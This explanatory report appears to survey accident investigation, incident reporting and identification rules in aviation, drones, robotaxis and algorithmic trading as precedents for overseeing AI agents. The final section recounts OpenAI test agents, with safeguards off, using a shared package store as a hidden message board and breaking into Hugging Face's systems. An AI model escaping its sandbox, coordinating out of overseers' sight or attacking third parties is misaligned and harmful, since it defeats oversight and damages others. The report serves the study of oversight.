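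Pilots' unions objected that airlines could use the longer recordings to discipline crews, and that prosecutors could use them too. US rules forbid the FAA from using a voice recording to fine pilots or act against their licences. The FAA said nobody had reported it misusing a recording, but acknowledged that it has no control over what an airline does once the recorder is returned.

Even a complete cockpit recording would not have explained the missing bolts. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that nearby rivets could be repaired, then closed it without the bolts. Boeing's procedures required a removal record, which would have led to an inspection of the finished work, but nobody created the record. None of the staff said they knew who had opened the plug. The NTSB found that Boeing had known for at least ten years that workers did not always follow this procedure, and that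 its corrective actions, which the FAA had accepted, had not worked.

### Investigation without blame

ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) to the Chicago Convention contains the international rules on accident investigation. The country where an accident happens must investigate it, but may delegate the work to another country. If the accident happens over the high seas, the country of registration investigates. The countries of registration, operation, design and manufacture can each appoint a representative to take part, with technical advisers. If the country where the accident happened does not investigate, one of these others may ask to take over, and may proceed with whatever information it has if it gets no reply within 30 days.

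The country of manufacture has useful knowledge of the design, but it also has an interest in the result of the investigation. Ethiopia led the inquiry into the 2019 crash of a 737 MAX, and the NTSB took part for the United States. When Ethiopia issued its final report in December 2022, the NTSB objected that Ethiopia had given too little attention to the crew's performance, and published its own comments. The NTSB had access to the evidence and could disagree publicly, but it had no control over the findings.

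Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents. The investigating body must be independent of the aviation authority, whose decisions may be among the causes. Investigators must have unrestricted access to the evidence, and any proceedings over blame must be separate. Interviews and cockpit recordings should normally not be used in those proceedings, but a designated national authority can release them if it decides that the value of disclosure outweighs the likely harm to the current and future investigations.

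Countries must also investigate serious incidents, which are events with a high probability of an accident, if the aircraft weighs more than 2,250 kg. Since 26 November 2026 the annex has also applied to certificated remotely piloted aircraft, and investigators can examine the control station and its data link as evidence. Inspectors of uncrewed ships have no comparable right to examine a control room abroad.

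Investigators of this kind usually can't require anyone to act on their conclusions. The NTSB, for example, recommended 25-hour recorders more than five years before Congress required them. The AI incident review boards that some people have proposed would probably lack that power too.

### Reporting mistakes before an accident

Most mistakes in aviation do not cause an accident, and the person who made one may be the only one who knows about it. EU Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers and others to report any event that appears on an official list within 72 hours. An employer that receives a report has another 72 hours to pass it to the national authority. If the employer's analysis finds a safety risk, the employer must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days of the original report.

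The regulation protects people who report their own mistakes. Authorities may not bring proceedings over an unintended breach that they know about only from the report, and employers may not punish staff for it. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System is voluntary and confidential. NASA has run it since 1976 on behalf of the FAA, so reports go to an agency that cannot punish anyone. NASA's staff remove identifying details before they share the contents. Unlike the European rules, the system lets a pilot who reports an unintended violation within ten days avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of it from another source. The pilot must not have committed a crime or had an accident, and must have had no other violation in the previous five years.

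Denmark provides some of the best evidence that people report more when they are protected from punishment. Its air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports a year when they risked punishment for what they disclosed. In 2001 a new law promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment, and they filed more than 900 in the first year. The same law made reporting compulsory and penalised failure to report, so the increase cannot be attributed to protection alone. But a duty to report is hard to enforce when nobody else saw the mistake, so protection probably accounts for much of the increase. These figures do not show whether the extra reports made flying safer.

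Such schemes often weaken deterrence very little, even though they let a careless pilot file a report and keep flying. Many American pilots do treat a report to NASA as a kind of insurance. But suppose the authority would discover one unintended violation in fifty on its own, and the penalty would cost the pilot $5,000. The expected penalty is only $100, and even a larger one would do little to prevent a mistake that nobody meant to make.

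This defence is less convincing for a company, which can plan a violation and later describe it as a mistake. Holding the company to account then depends largely on the exceptions for deliberate and reckless conduct, and on whether prosecutors can find their own evidence. They did so in the 737 MAX case, which drew on messages between two of Boeing's technical pilots. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, to settle a charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA about MCAS.

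### Remote ID for drones

Airliners are expensive, and their owners need official permission to earn money from them. Registration is harder to enforce on drones because they are cheap and anyone can launch one from a field. At the end of 2022 the United States had about 727,000 commercial drones and 1.69 million recreational ones, according to *Drones* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

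The FAA requires owners to register drones unless they weigh 0.55 pounds or less and are flown only for recreation. Registered drones must generally also have Remote ID, which the FAA calls a "digital license plate". It broadcasts an identifier and the drone's position and speed over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. If Remote ID is built in, the signal also gives the operator's location. Owners of older drones can attach a separate module, which broadcasts the takeoff location instead of the operator's location.

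The broadcast does not include the owner's name. A police officer who picks up the signal has to match the identifier to the FAA's register, which is closed to the public. When the GAO examined the system, officers had to send each request to one of 25 FAA agents, who typically replied within 48 hours. Each agent covered roughly 97,000 drones and also worked on cases such as drug smuggling. All seven law enforcement agencies that the GAO asked said this process would significantly delay their response. State and local police generally knew little about Remote ID.

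The FAA was building a connection to the register, and the Department of Homeland Security was developing an app that police could use with it. Neither agency had a timetable. The FAA could not start testing its connection without an app, and the department had no plan for connecting the one it was developing. Later in 2024 local police still had no direct access, according to Fox News' *Mystery drones could be identified faster using new detection tool*. In June 2025 the president ordered the FAA to provide automated access in real time.

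Compliance also started slowly. Operators were supposed to comply by September 2023, but the FAA conceded that many might find this "difficult or impossible" and delayed enforcement for six months. Since 16 March 2024, violators have risked fines and the loss of their drone pilot certificates, according to State Aviation Journal's *FAA Ends Discretionary Enforcement Policy on Drone Remote Identification*. These penalties are not evidence of how many drones actually broadcast, and an operator who intends to break the law has good reason to switch the signal off.

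Remote ID may still help with such an operator. Justice Department officials told the GAO that it could help them separate registered drones from unregistered ones that might have a criminal purpose. But police would need another way, such as radar, to detect a drone that isn't broadcasting, and would then know only that it wasn't broadcasting. The rule's main strength is that it requires manufacturers to build in the equipment. Most buyers then comply with little effort, and the FAA has far fewer manufacturers to supervise than owners.

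### What silence cost near Washington

On 29 January 2025 a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard both. The helicopter was not broadcasting ADS-B Out, a signal that most aircraft in busy American airspace must send every second to report their position, altitude and speed. Other aircraft can pick up the signal if they have a receiver, known as ADS-B In.

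The Army crew was allowed to fly with ADS-B Out off. A 2018 agreement between the FAA and the Pentagon exempted certain military aircraft from having to use it, and Congress later wrote the exemption into law, according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026). The exemption was meant for sensitive missions, but the Army brigade's standard procedure was to keep ADS-B Out off on all missions, McKenny told the NTSB's board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026). The collision happened during a pilot's annual evaluation flight.

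The helicopter could not have broadcast even if the crew had wanted it to. Its transponder had the wrong settings, and the aircraft had sent no ADS-B data since the Army installed the unit in April 2023, according to Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. The test after installation should have caught this, and the Army had no routine check that might have found it later. Investigators found wrong settings on several other helicopters in the battalion. The exemption probably helped hide the problem, since nobody had reason to be surprised when an exempt helicopter sent no data.

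A broken solder joint also made the transponder send the wrong aircraft address. The error did not contribute to the collision, because no other aircraft nearby was using that address, but it shows that an identifier can be false without fraud.

The missing broadcast was not the main cause of the accident. *ADS-B Issues Didn’t Hamper ATC in DCA Midair Collision* (Thurber, 2025) reported that the helicopter's older transponder signal worked until the collision. The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach, according to *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (AINonline, 2026).

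Better use of ADS-B might still have prevented the collision. The jet's existing equipment alerted its pilots 19 seconds beforehand. In NTSB simulations, a system with ADS-B In could have alerted them 59 seconds beforehand (Ryan 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). The exemption alone does not explain the 40-second difference, because the jet would also have needed the new equipment. But such warnings are less reliable when some aircraft do not broadcast.

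The military has a reason to want exemptions, since the signals are largely unencrypted and anyone with a flight-tracking app can follow the aircraft. But the Army's own investigation, published in October 2026, recommended using ADS-B Out around Washington and the busiest commercial airports. The Army has also inspected the settings on all 3,585 of its helicopters. A Senate bill would allow exemptions only for sensitive government missions. It failed in the House of Representatives in February 2026 by 264 votes to 133, one vote short of the two-thirds the procedure required. The House passed its own bill in April, which gives the military more latitude, and the two chambers were still negotiating in October.

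## Driverless cars: crash reports and suspended permits

Driverless cars were probably the first AI systems to face registration, compulsory incident reports and outside inspection together. Each car has a licence plate and a vehicle identification number, like any other car. In the United States, companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. In California, a company also needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which can suspend it. Cruise, a robotaxi company in which General Motors (GM) held about 79%, had to deal with all of these requirements after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023.

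### The crash reporting order

NHTSA issued a standing order on crash reports in June 2021 and served it on 108 companies, including carmakers, electronics firms and ride-hailing services, according to Inside Global Tech (2021). The order binds only the companies it names, now 106. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, at least in certain places or conditions, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed but require a human to keep watching the road.

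The current rules took effect in June 2025 and appear in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash meets one of these conditions:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an airbag going off, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
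| A vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report |
| Other damage above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Smaller damage, if the automated car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

The five days start when the company hears of the crash, even if only through an unproven claim in a news story or lawsuit. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

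The 2025 amendment removed the one-day deadline for reporting the most serious crashes and the requirement to file a report every month even if nothing had happened. Companies also no longer have to report minor crashes in which another vehicle ran into the automated car. NHTSA expects companies to spend about 19,200 hours a year on reports, down from 31,300. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, calls the programme vital but objected that the new version exempts some crashes that companies used to report and does little about underreporting.

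In May 2026 NHTSA decided to leave the order unchanged and announced plans to turn it into a regulation. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) forecasts reports of about 5,425 crashes a year involving automated driving systems and 3,704 involving Level 2 systems. NHTSA made these forecasts to estimate the paperwork, but it says the Level 2 figure is consistent with the reports it has been receiving.

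### What the reports leave out

Suppose one company has 100 crashes in ten million miles and another has 20 in one million. The second company has a fifth of the crashes but twice the crash rate. The order does not require companies to report mileage or the number of cars, so nobody can work out the rate from the public data. NHTSA declined to add mileage in 2026, saying that the order is meant to give early warning of defects and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. That is reasonable for NHTSA, but less helpful to a city that wants to know which company's cars are safer.

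Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three items from the public: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. NHTSA still receives these items, but an outside researcher would need them to notice that one software fault had caused several crashes.

Some companies also know much more about their crashes than others, as NHTSA warns in *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Driverless cars typically have many sensors and a data link, so the company learns of a crash quickly. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, and the manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. A carmaker with good data links can therefore look more dangerous than one that relies on customer complaints.

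NHTSA does not require companies to report near misses, which would mean more work for them. It also does not require outside verification, which it thinks would delay reports that should arrive while the evidence is fresh. Delay is a good argument against verifying the first report, but a weaker one against checking later updates. NHTSA does compare the reports with police records, news stories and complaints, and it needs to. When it opened an investigation into Cruise in October 2023, it knew about two of the four incidents it cited only from social media.

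Even incomplete reports can lead to repairs. By April 2023 NHTSA had used them to encourage several voluntary recalls, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023).

### What Cruise showed the regulators

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco and drove off. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

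The car's cameras recorded all of this. Cruise and GM later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told regulators, and Cruise (2024) published the firm's report. The firm interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors and found that more than 100 employees had been told about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. The briefing team planned to play a 45-second video, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news stories that wrongly blamed their car for the first impact.

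The internet connection faltered during the NHTSA briefing, and the presenter paused the video at the moment of impact and never resumed it. Cruise sent the agency the full video less than three hours later, and NHTSA's staff watched it and discovered the dragging.

The DMV had to wait longer for the full video. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage it saw on 3 October ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Quinn Emanuel, however, concluded that Cruise had probably played the full video on 3 October, or tried to, although a forensic review could not establish which version the DMV saw.

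Quinn Emanuel did not interview any of the regulators, so its account of the meetings rests mainly on one side's memories and messages. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) also points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM, and that its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions.

At one briefing that day, the video did play properly. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials noticed the second movement and had Cruise replay it up to six times. The recording was clear enough to show the dragging, but Cruise controlled who saw it and when. A port inspector, by contrast, can read a ship's oil record book without depending on the crew to present it well.

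Cruise's written reports were worse than its briefings. NHTSA's form called for details from before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, and a company lawyer revised it without adding the dragging. In the ten-day update, Cruise said there was nothing new. On 3 November, after GM had pressed for a fuller account, Cruise reported that its car had pulled the woman forward.

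### The suspension and the recall

The DMV had already suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. The main reasons it gave were that the cars might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved in an incident and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The order took effect immediately, and asking for a hearing would not postpone it. Police could impound any car that Cruise operated under a suspended permit. Cruise could still test cars with a human safety driver.

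To get the permits back, Cruise had to explain what had caused the dragging and why it had not shared the complete video at first, and show how it had tested its changes. The DMV had no authority outside the state, but within days Cruise chose to halt driverless service everywhere else too.

On 2 November Cruise filed a recall covering 950 of its driving systems. US law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to notify NHTSA and provide a remedy, but the cars do not have to go back to a garage. Cruise's remedy was a software update that would have kept the car still after the October collision.

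One crash justified recalling 950 Cruise driving systems because they all ran the same faulty software. Any of them might have failed in the same way if a collision had left someone low on the ground in front of the car. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for the same reason, but software is easier to repair than an aircraft. A company can send one update to its whole fleet, and Cruise, which ran its own cars, did not have to persuade thousands of private owners to install it.

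An update can also spread a new fault just as quickly, and an inspector cannot tell by looking at a car whether the new code works. NHTSA later required Cruise to report significant software updates every 90 days.

### The fines and the end of the service

In NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, about a year after the crash, Cruise agreed to pay a federal penalty of $1.5 million, about 1% of the current maximum, for the two incomplete reports. For at least two years, it also had to report its mileage in each zip code and its cars' known traffic violations, neither of which the standing order requires.

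In November 2024 Cruise also admitted, to resolve a criminal charge, that it had given NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The company agreed to pay $500,000 and set up a compliance programme, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years. The admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators.

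The two federal fines total $2 million. Cruise lost $1.7 billion in 2024, according to Quartz's *General Motors Company (GM) reports earnings*, or about $4.6 million a day. If the suspension wasted even one day of that spending, it cost more than both fines. Cruise never restarted its driverless service. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, having invested more than $10 billion in Cruise since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). GM (2025) reported $0.5 billion in charges that quarter from ending the business.

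It is unclear how much of this the suspension caused. GM (2024) attributed its decision to growing competition and the time and money that expansion would require. Cruise had lost even more in 2023, $2.7 billion, although its cars carried passengers for most of that year. Fortune (2025) reported that GM expected to save about $1 billion a year by closing the service. A more profitable company might have survived the same suspension. But Cruise had to shelve its expansion while its competitors kept driving, which very likely cost it more than $2 million. For a company deciding how much to tell a regulator, the threat to its permit matters far more than fines of this size.

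### Inspectors in Britain and police in California

NHTSA investigates crashes like Cruise's to find defects, and the DMV investigates them to decide whether a company should keep its permit. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who, like aviation investigators, work to learn from incidents involving self-driving vehicles and reduce the risk of more, without assigning blame. They can enter premises, examine evidence and require people to provide information. In a case like Cruise's, they could demand the recording instead of relying on a video call to see it.

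The inspectors depend on wider rules that Britain is still putting in place. In June 2025 the government planned to have the whole act working in the second half of 2027, and in December 2025 it asked for evidence on the detailed rules. It also brought forward its target for pilot driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026. On that timetable, passengers could ride in driverless vehicles more than a year before the full investigation system is ready.

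In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo robotaxi after it made an illegal U-turn, but they had nobody to ticket because traffic tickets normally go to the driver. Since 1 July 2026, a 2024 state law, Assembly Bill 1777, has allowed police to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company instead, which the company must report to the DMV. The law sets no fine for the notice itself, so its effect depends on what the DMV does with the company's permit.

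The same law lets emergency officials tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, such as the streets around a fire, and the company must direct its fleet to comply within two minutes. An officer can use either power without working out why a car misbehaved, and only has to identify the company, which the permit system already makes responsible for every car in its fleet.

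## Trading algorithms: identification codes and order records

A trading algorithm is a program that buys and sells on financial markets, often within milliseconds and without anyone approving each trade. Unlike a robotaxi, it has no physical form that police can impound. Automated trading is the closest older precedent for AI agents because regulators have had to enforce rules on software that acts on someone's behalf, faster than any supervisor can.

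Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) defines trading as algorithmic if a computer decides things such as whether and when to place an order, at what price and in what quantity, with little or no human involvement. A program that only passes orders on to an exchange does not count.

### Codes for the algorithms that decide and execute

In the EU, most of the rules come from MiFID II, a package of financial market law that has applied since January 2018. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017) requires exchanges to keep details of every order they receive, including rejected ones. Each record includes the identity of the firm that submitted the order and the client it acted for. It also includes a code for the person or algorithm in the firm that decided to trade, and another for the one that carried out the decision.

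The program that decides what to trade is often separate from the one that places the orders. The first might decide to buy 20,000 shares in a carmaker, while the second splits the purchase into small orders to avoid pushing up the price.

The firm makes up the codes for its own algorithms. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has the same rule in its handbook. The FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision* requires each code to belong to a single program or trading strategy, whatever it trades. The firm must use the code consistently and never give it to another algorithm.

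A regulator who sees the code "CARS-07" in an order record learns only that all orders with that code came from one program, and has to ask the firm what the program does. A dishonest firm would gain little by giving one algorithm two codes to break up a suspicious pattern, because every order also carries the firm's own identifier.

A larger gap arises when the decision comes from outside the firm that submits the order. If a hedge fund's algorithm trades through a broker, the exchange's record identifies the broker and the fund, but the field for the algorithm that made the decision is left blank.

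### One order from algorithm to regulator

Suppose a Paris investment firm manages money for a Belgian company and may trade without asking the company first. One of the firm's algorithms decides to buy 20,000 shares, and a second sends the exchange an order for the first 500.

| Step | What the record holds | Field |
|---|---|---|
| The firm submits the order | The firm's 20-character identifier | 1 |
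| | The client's identifier | 3 |
| | The code of the algorithm that decided | 4 |
| | The code of the algorithm that executed | 5 |
| The exchange receives it | The date and time | 9 |
| | A sequence number | 15 |
| | An identification code for the order | 20 |
| | The event, such as a new order or a cancellation | 21 |
| A seller's order matches it | A code that links the order to the trade | 48 |
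| The firm reports the trade | The deciding algorithm's code again | 57 of a separate report |

The firm must report the trade to its national regulator by the end of the next working day. It does not report orders, but both the firm and the exchange must keep records of them for five years and hand them over on request, as the European Commission explained when it adopted the standard.

The order records matter most when no trade takes place. If the algorithm placed forty large orders to give a false impression of demand and cancelled each one before anybody could accept it, there would be no trades to report, and a regulator would have to get the evidence from the exchange's order records. Each client has the same identifier at every firm, so the regulator can also find a client that spreads such orders across several brokers.

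The regulator can then use the algorithm's identification code to look up its records in the firm's files. Firms must record each material change to their trading software, including who made it and who approved it, so the regulator can find a person to question.

An exchange has no obvious reason to falsify its records to protect a trader, unlike a ship's crew, which keeps the oil record book for its own ship. Firms must also check their own logs against the exchange's. The algorithm codes are the weak point because the exchange has to rely on the firm to report them correctly.

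### Clocks and the use of the records

Regulators can prove some kinds of abuse only if they know which of two orders came first. For example, a broker might learn that a client is about to buy and then buy just before the client does. Sequence numbers show which order came first on a single exchange, but regulators can compare orders on two exchanges only by using the exchanges' clocks.

The original MiFID II rule, as the FCA reproduces it, required high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of Coordinated Universal Time. Clocks used for voice trading could be off by up to a second. If two clocks can each be wrong by 100 microseconds, the measured gap between two orders can be wrong by 200. A broker's order stamped 300 microseconds before the client's therefore did come first, but a difference of 150 would not show which order came first.

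A new version of the time-stamp rules has applied since 2 March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ*. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), the required accuracy still depends on the kind of trading. Exchanges and traders must be able to show exactly where their systems apply time stamps, and must review their compliance every year.

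Reporting under MiFID II's companion regulation and two related EU laws costs roughly €1 billion to €4.2 billion a year, according to Linklaters' *ESMA’s final report proposes annual net cost savings*. To reduce these costs, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) proposes in its *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) to merge the three reporting systems but keep the five-year record-keeping duty. The report also lists optional fields that supervisors should stop prioritising, and the algorithm codes are not among them.

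National authorities told ESMA that they use the reports extensively, including to detect market abuse. This is their own assessment of data they use, and it does not show how often an algorithm's identification code helped when the firm's name would not have been enough.

### India's register of retail algorithms

EU rules assume that a professional firm is responsible for each algorithm, but in India many private investors trade with algorithms they have bought or written themselves. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) responded in February 2025 with a circular, *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*.

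Under the circular, which TaxGuru reprints, any algorithmic order sent through a broker's programming interface must carry an identifier issued by the stock exchange, whereas in the EU the firm would choose the code. The company that supplies the algorithm is legally the broker's agent, so the broker is responsible for what the supplier does. Investors who write their own algorithms must register them with the exchange, through their broker, only if they send orders faster than a set rate.

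The threshold keeps thousands of hobby projects off the register. It is also based on the assumption that slow algorithms are fairly harmless. That is probably true of their effect on an exchange's computers, but less certain when it comes to manipulating the price of a thinly traded share.

SEBI first planned to apply the scheme from 1 August 2025, then moved the date to 1 October after brokers and algorithm suppliers asked for more time. On 30 September, SEBI (2025) extended the timetable again. By then India had settled the rules but had not brought them fully into force, so the scheme had produced no evidence on whether exchange-issued identifiers work better than the EU's.

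### Tests, limits and the kill function

An identifier is useful after the event, but an algorithm can do a great deal of damage before anyone looks up its identifier. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) therefore also regulates how firms test and stop their algorithms.

Before a firm deploys or substantially updates an order-executing algorithm, it must test the algorithm away from the live market and get approval from someone senior management has chosen. The firm must also set limits in advance on what the algorithm may trade and how much. Once a year, the firm reviews its systems and checks that they can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the past six months.

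Firms carry out these checks on themselves. The risk management staff write the annual report, the internal auditors examine it and senior management approves it. Unlike an airliner's design, a trading algorithm does not need a public authority's approval before it is used.

While the algorithm is trading, automatic controls must block orders with abnormal prices or sizes and cap the number of messages. If a strategy repeats more than a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated staff member turns it back on. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.

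The firm must also have a "kill functionality", which lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange but cannot reverse completed trades. To cancel only some orders, the firm has to know which algorithm, trader or client sent each one, so identification helps to stop an algorithm as well as to investigate it.

ESMA (2026) issued guidance in February on areas where national supervisors had applied these rules differently, including testing and the controls that block orders. The regulation does not mention AI, and the guidance is not binding, but ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in the annual review, according to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*. The duty to record who made each change is less suited to a model that keeps learning from market data than to a program that people edit, because the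 model's behaviour could change without anyone touching the code.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In July 2012 Knight Capital, an American trading firm, updated the router that sent its customers' orders to the market. It was preparing for a new programme for retail investors at the New York Stock Exchange. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers.

The eighth server still held an old function that Knight no longer used. Knight had broken this function in 2005 by moving a section of code, one of two missteps described in Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*. Orders for the new programme triggered the old function, which could not detect when it had filled an order and so kept sending more.

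In the 45 minutes after the market opened on 1 August, the router sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others, according to the official order quoted by Courthouse News. It lost more than $460 million and nearly went bankrupt. A group of investors rescued it, and it later merged with a competitor.

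The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that an internal system at Knight had sent staff 97 emails about an error in the router before the market opened. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. It also had a tool for monitoring risk, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that the tool was not connected to order entry. Knight kept sending orders beyond its own limits while technicians looked for the fault.

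The SEC's case against Knight was the first under the market access rule, which the SEC had adopted in 2010. The rule makes the broker that sends orders to the market responsible for stopping bad ones. A broker's controls must deal with erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed credit and capital limits, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant.

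The fine was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it cannot have given the firm much more reason to be careful. Better identification would not have helped much either, since the orders were plainly Knight's. Knight lacked an automatic block. At the router's average speed, a five-second alert would have come after about 7,400 orders instead of 4 million, but only an automatic cutoff or a quick decision by staff would have stopped the rest.

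The rule already required such a block in August 2012. Knight's chief executive was supposed to certify each year that the firm's controls complied with the rule, but the 2012 certificate lacked that statement. An inspector who read the certificate and asked about the omission might have found the problem before it disrupted trading.

### Regulation AT and the fight over source code

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, wanted to go further. Prices had plunged and recovered within minutes in the "flash crash" of May 2010, and some officials saw Knight's collapse as a sign that the crash was not an isolated event. In December 2015 the CFTC published a proposal called Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), which its commissioners had approved unanimously.

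The proposal would have required certain automated traders to register even if they traded only their own money. It detailed the controls that traders, brokers and exchanges would need. Most controversially, it would have let the CFTC obtain a registered firm's source code without a subpoena.

Most of the industry objected. The first 54 comment letters included opposition to registration, the source code rule and the detailed controls, and all 19 sent after a public meeting expressed concern. The CFTC proposed a softer version in November 2016, but in June 2020 it voted three to two to withdraw both versions. CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) includes the commissioners' arguments.

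The chairman, Heath Tarbert, argued that the proposal wrongly treated automated trading as inherently riskier than other electronic trading. He also thought a list of controls drawn up in 2015 would soon be out of date, and noted that futures volumes had since grown by more than 50%. He argued that exchanges understood the risks better than the CFTC did and had their own reasons to manage them. Another commissioner, Brian Quintenz, called the source code rule a "likely unconstitutional" overreach.

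Rostin Behnam, who voted against withdrawal, answered that disruptions had continued while the CFTC did nothing. In autumn 2019, trading in Eurodollar futures, which are bets on interest rates, reportedly began generating ten times as much data. The exchange raised its penalties for excessive messages and cut off repeat offenders, but Behnam argued that mandatory limits could have prevented the episode. Dan Berkovitz, who also dissented, conceded that parts of the proposal "may have been a bridge too far" but saw no reason to discard all of it.

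The CFTC proposed three principles for exchanges in place of Regulation AT. The principles would require exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading, put controls on all electronic orders, and tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. Behnam complained that the principles were only three sentences long, compared with more than six pages for Regulation AT, and required nothing exchanges weren't already doing.

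Knight's case weakens the argument from self-interest, because few firms have had a stronger financial reason to control their software, and Knight still failed to. It also weakens the argument for reading source code. Knight's new code was not at fault, and an inspector who studied it would have learned nothing about the old code on the eighth server. Source code is probably more useful for proving that somebody designed an algorithm to manipulate prices, and the CFTC can still get a subpoena for that purpose.

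The objections to registration were weaker. A list of automated traders would not have exposed anyone's trade secrets, but it was dropped along with the rest.

### Brokers and exchanges that can refuse an order

American regulators could give up on registering traders because they already had authority over the exchanges and brokers that traders must use. The EU also relies on its authority over exchanges and brokers. Some brokers let clients send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's trading code, but those orders must still pass through controls that only the broker can set. The broker must be able to block an order, stop all of a client's orders or withdraw access. It remains responsible for the trading, so it has good reason to investigate a client before giving it access.

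The broker does not always know who is behind an order. If a client passes its access on to clients of its own, the broker must be able to tell their orders apart and can cut those clients off, but it need not know who they are.

The algorithm codes, order records and kill function all depend on every order having to pass through a licensed broker or exchange that can refuse it. An AI agent that sends emails or runs code on its owner's computer may not have to go through any such intermediary. A trading program on a decentralised cryptocurrency exchange doesn't either, because software matches the trades without a broker.

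## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents: records and outside investigators

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. Hugging Face had records of the attack and OpenAI had records of the agents, but at least a week passed before anyone connected the two.

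### From a message board to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through a particular weakness. An agent passes a task by retrieving a secret string, called a flag, from the target. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the most the models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

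Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task worked out that it could leave messages for other agents in a shared store of software packages, and it asked them for ideas. Other agents soon found this message board. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one wrote in its reasoning.

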